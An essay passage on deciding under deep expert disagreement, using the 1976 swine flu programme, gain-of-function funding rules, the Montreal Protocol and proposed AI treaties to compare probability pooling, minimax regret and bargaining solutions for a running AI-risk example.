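- The virus might be spreading unnoticed. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 an outbreak at an Army camp in April came months before the widespread outbreaks of late summer.
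- If people died while the vaccine sat in storage, the public would blame the government. A colleague warned Sencer how it would sound: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator."
- The White House had little time for a second decision. "So why decide twice?" asked Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director.

Krause headed the federal institute for infectious disease research in 1976 and supported mass vaccination. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), he still calls the case against stockpiling the vaccine strong, because people needed to be vaccinated before the epidemic that experts feared for September and October. But he also cites a later calculation that each infected person would have infected only 1.1 to 1.2 others, too few for a major epidemic. The World Health Organization did recommend waiting, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, finds that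 it did so because its member states had limited capacity to make vaccine.

The medical objections depend on how much protection a delay would lose. In the example, suppose that manufacture accounts for half of the 2 units wasted if no pandemic comes, and that starting late would lose 10% of the benefit if one does. Suppose also that surveillance never misses a pandemic or raises a false alarm.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
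| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccinate at once | +1.80 | +4.07 | +2.94 | −0.45 |
| Manufacture, then wait for an outbreak | +2.18 | +4.44 | +3.31 | +0.38 |

Both experts now prefer to wait. Both pools also favour the stockpile, so the official no longer has to choose between them. Expert 2 would return to immediate vaccination if the delay lost more than 16% of the benefit, and expert 1 if it lost more than 22%. Sencer and Alexander were therefore divided over how fast the country could vaccinate, a question that others could have helped to answer. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking military logistics officers whether they could do it in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up. Leading sceptics in the states later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak.

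A two-step plan could win B's support as well. If a reliable warning would precede any AI catastrophe, B would gain from paying up to about 0.96 units for preparations now and the rest of the 20 only after the warning. But the plan is worthless to both parties if the warning comes too late to act on.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommend separating vaccine production from vaccination. They suggest that Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That would have met O'Neill's objection, because nobody would have had to decide twice. It would also have protected the programme from a hostile budget office or a White House preoccupied with an election. Disputes over children's doses and legal liability delayed vaccination until October anyway, and no second outbreak had occurred by then. With a trigger, the vaccine would have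 stayed in storage and caused no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Ford had announced the programme without setting a trigger for ending it, which made it hard to change course. In July and August his advisers were still telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. For experts who refuse to give probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend a version of Alexander's question: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" In the example, expert 2 would call off vaccination on learning that the virus was mild and expert 1 would not, so their answers would reveal the disagreement that their votes had hidden.

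## Funding rules for risky virus research, with estimates orders of magnitude apart

"Gain-of-function" research makes a virus more transmissible or more harmful in order to learn how a pandemic might begin. Supporters expect it to improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In a dispute about this research on influenza, scientists on both sides published probabilities, which the swine flu advisers of 1976 had not stated, and the figures differed by a factor of about 40 million. The US government funds some gain-of-function research, so it has had to set rules while the experts disagree about the danger.

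### Two estimates from one accident record

The argument began with two studies, published in 2012, that produced strains of bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby wanted such work to stop until someone had measured the risk, and they made a rough estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

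They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That implies between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths, and an expected toll of roughly 1,700 to 1.6 million per laboratory-year. (The article first printed somewhat different death tolls, which an erratum later corrected.)

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies in Rotterdam, told a symposium that he preferred no numbers to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense", but a month later he published his own estimate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from the same accident record and adjusted it for the precautions in his laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how much each of his assumptions contributes to the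 gap between the two upper estimates, with the responses from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only infections with viruses count, and the record has none | 4 | They have happened in other countries, and many accidents go unreported |
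| Risk depends on the number of workers | 3.4 | Some people with access are rarely in the laboratory |
| Sealed equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Many workers in the accident record were already protected |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | The same, and the drugs may not work on a new strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely |
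| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one at most | 100 | Only if someone notices the infection |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Possible, but then the research is less useful too |

Fouchier's estimate divides the risk by three round numbers, one 10 and two 100s, which lowers it by a factor of 100,000. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well individual precautions work, and called his figures conservative. But multiplying them assumes that each precaution works even when the others have failed. An earlier model put the chance that an escape would go undetected at 5% to 15%. If 5% of infections go unnoticed, even perfect quarantine can't lower the risk by more than a factor of 20, and the workers with those infections won't get antiviral drugs either. The laboratory's precautions also wouldn't help if someone carried the virus out by mistake.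 In three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless.

The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence than it looks. When an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could easily be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

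Fouchier's last assumption lowers the benefits of the research as well as the risk. If strains that spread among ferrets often spread poorly among people, they are less dangerous, but they also reveal less about which natural strains to fear. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of these strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, and health officials who relied on the research would focus on the wrong strain three times out of four.

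Neither side moved far. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that these points justified a "modest" reduction and left its size to impartial assessors. According to *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015), Fouchier went on to defend his figures against another critic. The two sides had estimated different risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic from a typical high-containment laboratory, while Fouchier estimated the chance of any onward infection from an unusually well-equipped one. Both sides could be largely right, in which case the sensible rule would depend on the laboratory. Fouchier wanted the work to resume only where precautions matched those already in place.

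### Twelve years of shifting the burden of proof

When experts disagree this widely, much depends on whether research may proceed by default. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) recounts that influenza researchers voluntarily paused the experiments from January 2012 to February 2013, and that the government then adopted a policy for funding work on bird flu. Work that met the policy could go ahead unless somebody showed that it was too dangerous. In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers then had to wait until somebody showed that the work was safe enough. The pause may have affected about 18 projects.

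The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment. Before it appeared, Rozell predicted that it would not produce a consensus, because the two sides disagreed even about what counted as evidence. Fouchier, for instance, did not regard the recent government accidents as relevant to his laboratory. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. If ten laboratories did the work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply 0.1% to 1% a year. The assessors' highest figure would then only just reach the critics' lowest, though it would still be millions of times higher than Fouchier's.

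The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected in *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) that Gryphon "basically guesses" the probability on which its absolute estimates depend. Two of the assessors, Ritterson and Casagrande, themselves called for the basic research on laboratory accidents that the field lacked, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017).

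From 2017, the government used a review process that did not require an agreed risk estimate. Federal reviewers considered the few most worrying proposals case by case, and the researchers had to argue that the benefits justified the risk. Other work went ahead as usual. A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had already prepared for it when President Trump issued an executive order that month suspending federally funded work that might be dangerous. NIH then withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The suspension stopped 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

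*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, puts most of the burden on researchers. It bans federal funding for work that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and would, for example, make a pathogen more transmissible. Every applicant must state in writing whether a project might qualify. Borderline projects go to an independent board, which must be satisfied that they fall outside the ban. A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose up to five years of federal funding. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

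Between 2013 and 2026 the burden of proof moved from the critics to the researchers, although the two sides still disagreed about the risk. The new policy sets no probability above which research is too dangerous, and Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that it could prove too lax or too strict. Banning research also carries risk. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a representative of the American microbiologists' society as saying that the government was gambling with research needed to detect and treat disease.

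### Why an average would not have helped

An official who averaged the two upper estimates for one laboratory, 0.1% a year and 3 in 100 billion, would have got very different results depending on the method. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 0.05%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 6 million. If a pandemic would kill 17 million people, the first mean implies 8,500 expected deaths per laboratory per year and the second implies three.

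If Fouchier dropped the factor of 100 for quarantine, the linear pool would stay at 0.05%, while the geometric pool and its expected death toll would rise tenfold. An official using the linear pool would in effect ignore Fouchier's estimate, while one using the geometric pool would rely on factors that nobody has measured.

In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the economist Charles Manski objects to averaging on more general grounds. He notes that climate scientists often give every model equal weight, a practice without a "compelling foundation", and that nobody has found a reliable way to set unequal weights. He would choose a policy that does reasonably well under all the forecasts rather than combine them.

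### Decisions from a whole range

Someone who holds imprecise probabilities describes their belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A and B could jointly say that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.2% and 20%. The value of the safeguards, which cost 20 units, then ranges from −19 to +80. If they cost less than 1 unit, they would be worth adopting at every probability in the set, and if they cost more than 100, they would be worth rejecting at every one. At a cost of 20, whether they are worth adopting depends on which probability is used, so the parties need a further rule.

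The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best choice the parties could have made had they known the true probability. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Expected loss if B is right | Expected loss if A is right | Largest loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
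| Refuse the safeguards | 2 | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Adopt them | 21 | 120 | 120 | 19 |
| Adopt 81% of them | 17.4 | 135.4 | 135.4 | 15.4 |

Under maximin, the parties adopt the safeguards in full, because the worst expected loss is then 120 instead of 200. They would do so at any cost up to 100, exactly as A would alone, so B's opinion has no effect. The choice also depends on whether they compare expected losses or final outcomes. A catastrophe is still possible with the safeguards in place, and the total loss would then be 1,020 units, compared with 1,000 without them. If the parties compared final outcomes, they would therefore refuse the safeguards under maximin. In the virus dispute, each side can point to its own worst case, either a pandemic caused by a laboratory escape or a natural one that the banned research would have helped to stop.

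Manski regards maximin as extremely conservative and prefers minimax regret, which accounts for wasted precautions as well as disasters. He and his colleagues have applied it to climate policy, treating both the choice of climate model and the discount rate as unknown within a range. For A and B, the maximum regret is 19 if they adopt the safeguards and 80 if they refuse them, so adopting them is the minimax-regret choice.

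The parties can do better if they can adopt the safeguards in part. If they adopt a share *x*, and costs and benefits are both proportional to *x*, the regret is 80 × (1 − *x*) if A is right and 19 × *x* if B is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 80/99, or about 81%. As with the linear pool, B could defend the rule as fair but could not defend this result, because B still expects to lose 15.4 from it.

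In earlier work on medical treatment and other public programmes, Manski used the same reasoning to argue for diversification. A health authority that doesn't know which of two treatments is better can give each to part of the population, as an investor spreads money over several assets. This limits the harm from a wrong choice, and if the authority assigns the treatments at random, it also learns which works better.

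Diversification works less well against catastrophes, because a pandemic that began in one laboratory would reach people everywhere, whereas a bad treatment harms only the patients who receive it. Comparing two sets of precautions by their infections could also take decades, since at a rate of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a hundred laboratories would produce about one infection every five years. Comparing near misses would be quicker, if staff reported them reliably.

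### Who sets the range

Minimax regret needs no weights, but its answer depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so adding a hundred experts who agreed with B would not change it. When the only choice is yes or no, the rule adopts the safeguards if the midpoint between those two estimates is above the decision threshold. For A and B the midpoint is 10.1%, the same as their linear pool, so A has the same incentive to exaggerate as under linear pooling. If the safeguards can be adopted in part, A could raise the share adopted from 81% to 92% by claiming a 50% risk, while B could lower it only to 80% by claiming that catastrophe was impossible.

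The result also depends on which options are considered. Suppose B proposes a subsidy for faster AI development, with a value of 100 if B is right and −200 if A is right, and the parties can choose only one option. The largest regret is now 119 for adopting the safeguards, 100 for refusing them and 280 for the subsidy. Under minimax regret, the parties would reject both the subsidy and the safeguards, although they would have adopted the safeguards before the subsidy was proposed. A party that understood this could change the outcome by proposing an option it never expected to be chosen.

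Someone must also decide which estimates belong in the range. In the virus dispute, an official could include Fouchier's figure, apply it only to laboratories like his, or leave it out because its largest factors are guesses. If the range includes Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, this choice would hardly affect minimax regret, because their figures set the top of the range. But an official who found their figures alarmist and left them out would be much more likely to allow the research.

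### Whether AI estimates are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would keep estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction out of policy altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that such estimates rest on neither similar past events nor a well-tested theory, and that nobody can show skill at forecasting something so rare. Like Shendruk, they think a number only makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that clear evidence might come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and do not spend much effort preparing for alien invasion.

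The virus dispute supports their doubts. Qualified scientists' estimates differed by a factor of millions, even though laboratory accidents had been recorded and the effects of vaccines and drugs had been measured. Estimates of AI catastrophe rest on much less evidence. The alien invasion is also a real problem for minimax regret, because the rule would recommend expensive planetary defences if anyone's estimate of a 20% chance of invasion could be included in the range.

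Critics reply that the same uncertainty would also prevent anyone from saying that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Some measures may meet that standard, for example because they also prevent ordinary accidents or crime. But if every policy had to meet it, the lowest estimate would determine the outcome, because a negligible risk justifies no spending on safeguards beyond the value of their side benefits. A would bear the whole burden of proof, even though Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think proof is unavailable.

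Even unreliable numbers can be useful if people show how they reached them. Because Fouchier published every factor, Lipsitch and Inglesby could say which ones they rejected and why, and the government could have paid for research on the two factors of 100. This is a reason to ask A and B for their calculations, but it doesn't justify trusting the average of their results.

The virologists came closest to agreement when they discussed safer experiments instead of arguing about probabilities. Rozell recommends removing hazards when designing research, for instance by using a less harmful virus, instead of relying on procedures to contain them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other ferret study, accepted that safer methods could answer some of the same questions. Where they can, a funder can require them without deciding whose estimate is right, because both sides get the knowledge they want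 at a lower risk.

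## Bargaining over ozone, climate and pandemic treaties

A funder can require safer methods in the laboratories it pays, but no authority can impose safeguards on sovereign states. States that disagree about a danger have to negotiate, and each can judge an offer by its own beliefs about the risk. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, began with such a disagreement and now has 198 parties.

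### From a modest cut to a phase-out

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the layer. By 1986 the United States wanted a treaty that would eventually cut CFCs by 95%. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, was willing only to cap production.

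Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation, told the Senate that the EC relied largely on the "self-serving data" of a few chemical companies. These companies wanted to keep their markets and put off the cost of switching to other products. The Americans came across an official EC instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. Benedick was hardly neutral, and companies outside Europe also resisted. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how leading chemical companies, including the American firm DuPont, first opposed binding rules and later supported them.

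The American position also partly reflected self-interest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces it in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* to an analysis that counted only the costs and benefits to the United States. That analysis favoured cutting CFCs, but similar reasoning turned the country against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Britain did the opposite, as Orszag and Dinan note in a comment on the article: it resisted limits on CFCs and supported limits on greenhouse gases. Because the two countries swapped sides, a general tendency towards caution or scepticism cannot explain their positions. Negotiators could therefore win support by changing a treaty's costs, as well as by arguing about the science.

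A 1985 convention had provided for research and monitoring but no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The 1987 protocol froze the consumption of CFCs and then required countries to halve it by 1998. That was far less than the Americans had wanted. But the parties also set up panels on science, environment, technology and economics, and promised to reconsider the limits regularly in light of the panels' findings, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010).

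In 1988 scientists reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont soon announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Smith (2010), the chief American negotiator in London, credits the success to the process that the protocol started rather than to the original agreement. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) calls this approach "start and strengthen". It suits a sceptical government because the first step requires little and later reviews might show that no further step is needed.

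### Trade restrictions and the fund

The protocol also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that had not joined, so outsiders risked losing both suppliers and customers. Developing countries that used small amounts of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the richer members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They promised $160 million over three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both later did.

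In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs had replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, while developing countries must cut them by 80% by 2045 or by 85% by 2047, depending on the country. The full schedule should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

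The parties have found it harder to sustain payments than targets. Technical advisers estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties settled on $695 million in November 2026, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country chooses its own pledge to limit greenhouse gases and faces no penalty for missing it. Any government can defend such a pledge at home, but one that thinks the danger is small can promise little without losing anything. Climate negotiators also had a harder task than ozone negotiators, because whole economies run on fossil fuels, while substitutes existed for many uses of CFCs and HFCs. Payments have faltered here as well. IIED's *Putting pledges into practice* describes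 major gaps in the climate funds after the United States withdrew its support, including money it had already promised.

### The disagreement point and the size of a payment

The fund made joining the protocol more attractive, and the trade restrictions made staying out less attractive. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. For A and B, no deal means no safeguards. Their gains and losses are measured from that outcome, so both get zero if they don't agree.

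With the safeguards, A expects to gain 80 and B expects to lose 19. If A also pays B an amount *t*, A gains 80 − *t* and B gains *t* − 19, so any payment between 19 and 80 leaves both better off. To choose among these deals, the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties maximise the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*(A) − *d*(A)) × (*u*(B) − *d*(B)),

where *u* is what a party expects from the deal and *d* is what it gets without one. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

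- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The units in which a party measures its gains make no difference.
- Removing a deal that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice.

In the example, (80 − *t*) × (*t* − 19) is largest when *t* is 49.5. With that payment, each party expects to be 30.5 better off, which under the linear pool was only their average gain. Like the flu advisers, A and B would agree for contradictory reasons, but they would know it, and each could defend the deal without conceding anything about the risk.

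The payment equals half of *r* × *L* × (*p*(A) − *p*(B)), or 250 times the difference between their credences. A therefore has a reason to understate the danger. Claiming a credence of 10% instead of 20% would lower the payment from 49.5 to 24.5. If A claimed less than 7.8%, the safeguards would no longer appear to bring a joint gain, and the deal would collapse. Under a linear pool, A would have exaggerated the danger instead. B can gain little by misreporting its credence, which is already close to zero, but it could exaggerate how much the safeguards would cost it.

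### Linking issues when nobody can pay

Governments may be unable or unwilling to pay for each other's consent, but they can offer concessions on other issues instead. Suppose A can offer B a concession of size *s*, between 0 and 1, such as faster approval of power plants for data centres. It raises B's payoff by 100*s* and lowers A's by 80*s*. With full safeguards, A then gains 80 − 80*s* and B gains 100*s* − 19. The Nash product is largest at *s* = 0.595.

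Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It chooses the efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. A could gain at most 64.8, by conceding just enough to compensate B, and B could gain at most 81, by taking the whole concession. At *s* = 0.595 each gets exactly half of its maximum, so both rules choose the same deal.

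They part company if A's parliament won't allow a concession larger than 0.4 and the parties can adopt the safeguards in part.

| | Concession | Share of safeguards adopted | A's gain | B's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either rule, no cap | 0.595 | 100% | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| Nash, cap of 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, cap of 0.4 | 0.4 | 95% | 43.9 | 22.0 |

The cap lowers the most B could gain from 81 to 32.4 and leaves A's maximum at 64.8. With full safeguards, A would get 74% of its maximum and B only 65%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces the safeguards until both get 68%. The Nash rule keeps the full safeguards, because A would lose proportionally more from reducing them than B would gain. Someone who cares mainly about reducing the risk will prefer the Nash rule here, while B could reasonably say that it should not lose out because of a limit that A's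 parliament imposed.

### Virus samples for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, relies on such a link. Countries where dangerous pathogens appear would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, which vaccine makers elsewhere need. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their output during a pandemic, donating at least 10% and selling the rest at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. Indonesia suggested defining an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a limited margin (South Centre, 2025).

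Poorer countries had wanted more than the agreed text provides. The Third World Network reports that African countries had asked manufacturers to donate at least 20% of production in international emergencies in general, and at one point proposed 15%. The text mentions only "options regarding access" in such cases.

The exchange has not begun, because countries left the details to an annex and the agreement cannot open for signature without it. In May 2026 they extended the talks for another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan report in *WHA79* (2026) that developing countries insisted on binding contracts, signed when a company gets access to a sample. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had objected to a March draft that obliged countries to share pathogens but did not oblige any party to share benefits. In November,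 negotiators reaffirmed that they would finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Even when a bargain links issues, the parties' estimates of the risk still affect what they will accept. A country hands over its samples whether or not a pandemic follows, but most of the promised vaccines arrive only if one does. A government that thinks a pandemic unlikely will therefore place little value on the promise. If A wants B's consent to AI safeguards, it should offer something B would value even if AI proves harmless.

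### Waiting for the other side to learn

Both parties may prefer to postpone a deal that would benefit them today. If A is sure the danger is real, it expects future evidence to alarm B, who might then accept the safeguards for less in return. B expects years without a disaster to calm A. *Waiting to Persuade*, by the economist Muhamet Yildiz, models this kind of mutual optimism. Two people divide a fixed sum, and chance determines who makes the offer in each round, which gives that person bargaining power. The model assumes that each person expects to make most of the offers, and that both revise their expectations as they see who is chosen.

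Suppose two parties each expect to make 80% of the offers, and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier rounds. The sum they are dividing shrinks by 1% a round. In the model's solution, they settle in the twelfth round, after losing about a tenth of the sum. Both know from the start when they will settle. They wait because early observations change beliefs the most, so each hopes the other will soon give in. When they settle, they still disagree widely about who will make the offers, since their expected shares add up to 129%.

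If their beliefs were ten times as firm, they would agree at once. Yildiz proved more generally in *Bargaining without Common Prior* that two parties settle immediately if their optimism will last long enough, because neither sees any point in waiting for the other to learn. By this reasoning, the stubbornness of the forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration should make an early bargain over AI easier to reach. The promise of decisive evidence by 2030 could delay a bargain, unless the parties agree now on a policy that will respond to that evidence.

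The model concerns bargaining power, not the probability of a disaster, though Yildiz expects the same logic to apply to optimism about what happens without a deal. In a review, *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2011) adds that optimistic parties tend to settle just before a deadline. This requires them to believe the deadline will hold. In October, after the pandemic negotiators had extended their deadline, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO* that some delegations saw no reason to rush.

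### Sharing a risk under different beliefs

When the possible loss is money, people who disagree about a risk can trade it. Suppose a flood would cost A 1,000 units, and A puts its probability at 20% while B puts it at 0.2%. B could sell A full insurance for 50. A would expect to receive 200 and B would expect to pay out 2, so both would be pleased. Now suppose a barrier costing 20 would halve the chance of a flood. A is insured and no longer needs it, and B, who now bears the whole loss, expects it to save only 1, so neither party wants to build it.

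Karl Borch and Robert Wilson worked out in the 1960s how people with the same beliefs should divide risks. Gollier's *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2003) extended the analysis to people who disagree. In an efficient division, people who tolerate risk better bear more of it, and their beliefs should count for more in the group's decisions. The weight given to a person's beliefs depends on their absolute risk tolerance, −*u*′(*x*)/*u*″(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is the utility of consuming *x*. Someone who has transferred all their risk to others should have no influence on the group's decisions.

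In two standard cases, the group's probability is one of the pools. It is a geometric pool, weighted by risk tolerance, if each person's risk tolerance does not change with wealth. It is a linear pool, weighted in a competitive market by wealth, if utility is logarithmic, so that risk tolerance rises in proportion to consumption. With the geometric pool, A's 20% and B's 0.2% combine to 7.0%, above the 4% threshold, if A tolerates three times as much risk as B, and to 0.7%, below the threshold, if B tolerates three times as much as A.

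Gollier's result depends on the group being able to divide its risks efficiently, which is impossible with extinction. B cannot take over A's share of the loss, because both would die, and no insurer would be left to pay. A company's willingness to gamble its own future on AI does not entitle it to a larger say over a danger that everyone else bears in full. Smaller catastrophes would leave survivors, but an insurer that had promised to compensate hundreds of millions of families would probably be bankrupt.

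A and B can still trade on their disagreement by making payment conditional on there being no catastrophe. Instead of paying B 49.5 now, A could promise to pay 55 at the end of the period if no catastrophe has occurred. With the safeguards in place, A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the promise costs A 49.5 in expectation. B puts the chance at 0.1% and values the promise at 54.9. Leaving interest aside, B gains about 5 units at no extra expected cost to A.

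### Proposed treaties on advanced AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models exceeded, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions. These incentives resemble those in the Montreal Protocol.

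The case for the treaty starts from an estimate of the risk that B does not share. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They add that a halt would reduce the danger of war, mass unemployment and misuse, which might attract people who do not fear losing control of AI. But the treaty would make the United States give up its lead, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. Halting progress is also a much larger first demand than halving CFCs, although they describe a way to introduce the treaty in stages.

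Once a treaty exists, its members need to differ less in their judgement than one might expect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, study agreements enforced by "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", secure processors that would prove how an AI chip is being used or block forbidden uses. In their model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each of two powers. If one cheats, a race follows. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. With *p* as the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and *v* as the cheater's chance of winning otherwise, cheating is worth *U* × (1 − *p*) × *v*. The treaty is stable if this is less than 1, or

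*v* < 1 / (*U* × (1 − *p*)).

The table gives the highest chance of winning at which each party would still keep the treaty, using A's and B's credences for *p*.

| | B (risk of 0.2%) | A (risk of 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning is worth 1.5 | 66.8% | 83.3% |
| Winning is worth 2 | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Winning is worth 1.5, and defeat by the rival 0.3 | 58.5% | 79.2% |

A's risk estimate is a hundred times B's, but it raises the limit by only a quarter in the first row, because the estimate enters the formula as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 99.8% for B and 80% for A. Raising the value of victory from 1.5 to 2 matters at least as much. If inspectors could detect cheating quickly enough to hold a cheater's chance of winning to 60%, both parties would keep a treaty in the first row. B would keep it without believing in the danger, because it might lose the race if it cheated.

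The last row relaxes an assumption that Aarne and Petrie call unrealistic, that states would mind defeat by a rival as much as extinction. B would then cheat at a 60% chance of winning, so faster detection would be necessary. Aarne and Petrie also make an algebra error. They write that the treaty is stable however likely the cheater is to win when *p* exceeds 1/*U*, but setting *v* to 1 shows that the correct limit is 1 − 1/*U*. If winning is worth 3, this stability would require a risk of 67%, not 33%.

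Persuading a country to join a treaty is harder than keeping it in, because one side may already be ahead. If B has an 80% chance of winning the race, it values racing at 1.5 × 0.998 × 0.8 = 1.20 and will refuse a treaty worth 1. In the same position, A would value racing at 0.96 and would sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that is behind could offer the leader concessions. If A is behind, racing is worth only 0.24 to it, so it could give B 0.2 to make up the difference and still get 0.8 from the treaty.

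### Who pays for agreement

If the two can transfer value freely, the Nash solution splits their joint gain equally, so B gets 1.48 rather than settling for 0.2, and A gets 0.52. If A were the leader instead, A would get 1.33 and B 0.67. The leader gets more in both cases, and gets the most when it is also the sceptic, because the party that loses less without a deal can bargain for a larger share.

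The same thing happens in the main example when the consequences of failure change. The gains below are relative to the situation before the talks.

| If the talks fail | Payment from A to B | A's gain | B's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 49.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| B loses 15 through trade restrictions | 42.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 |
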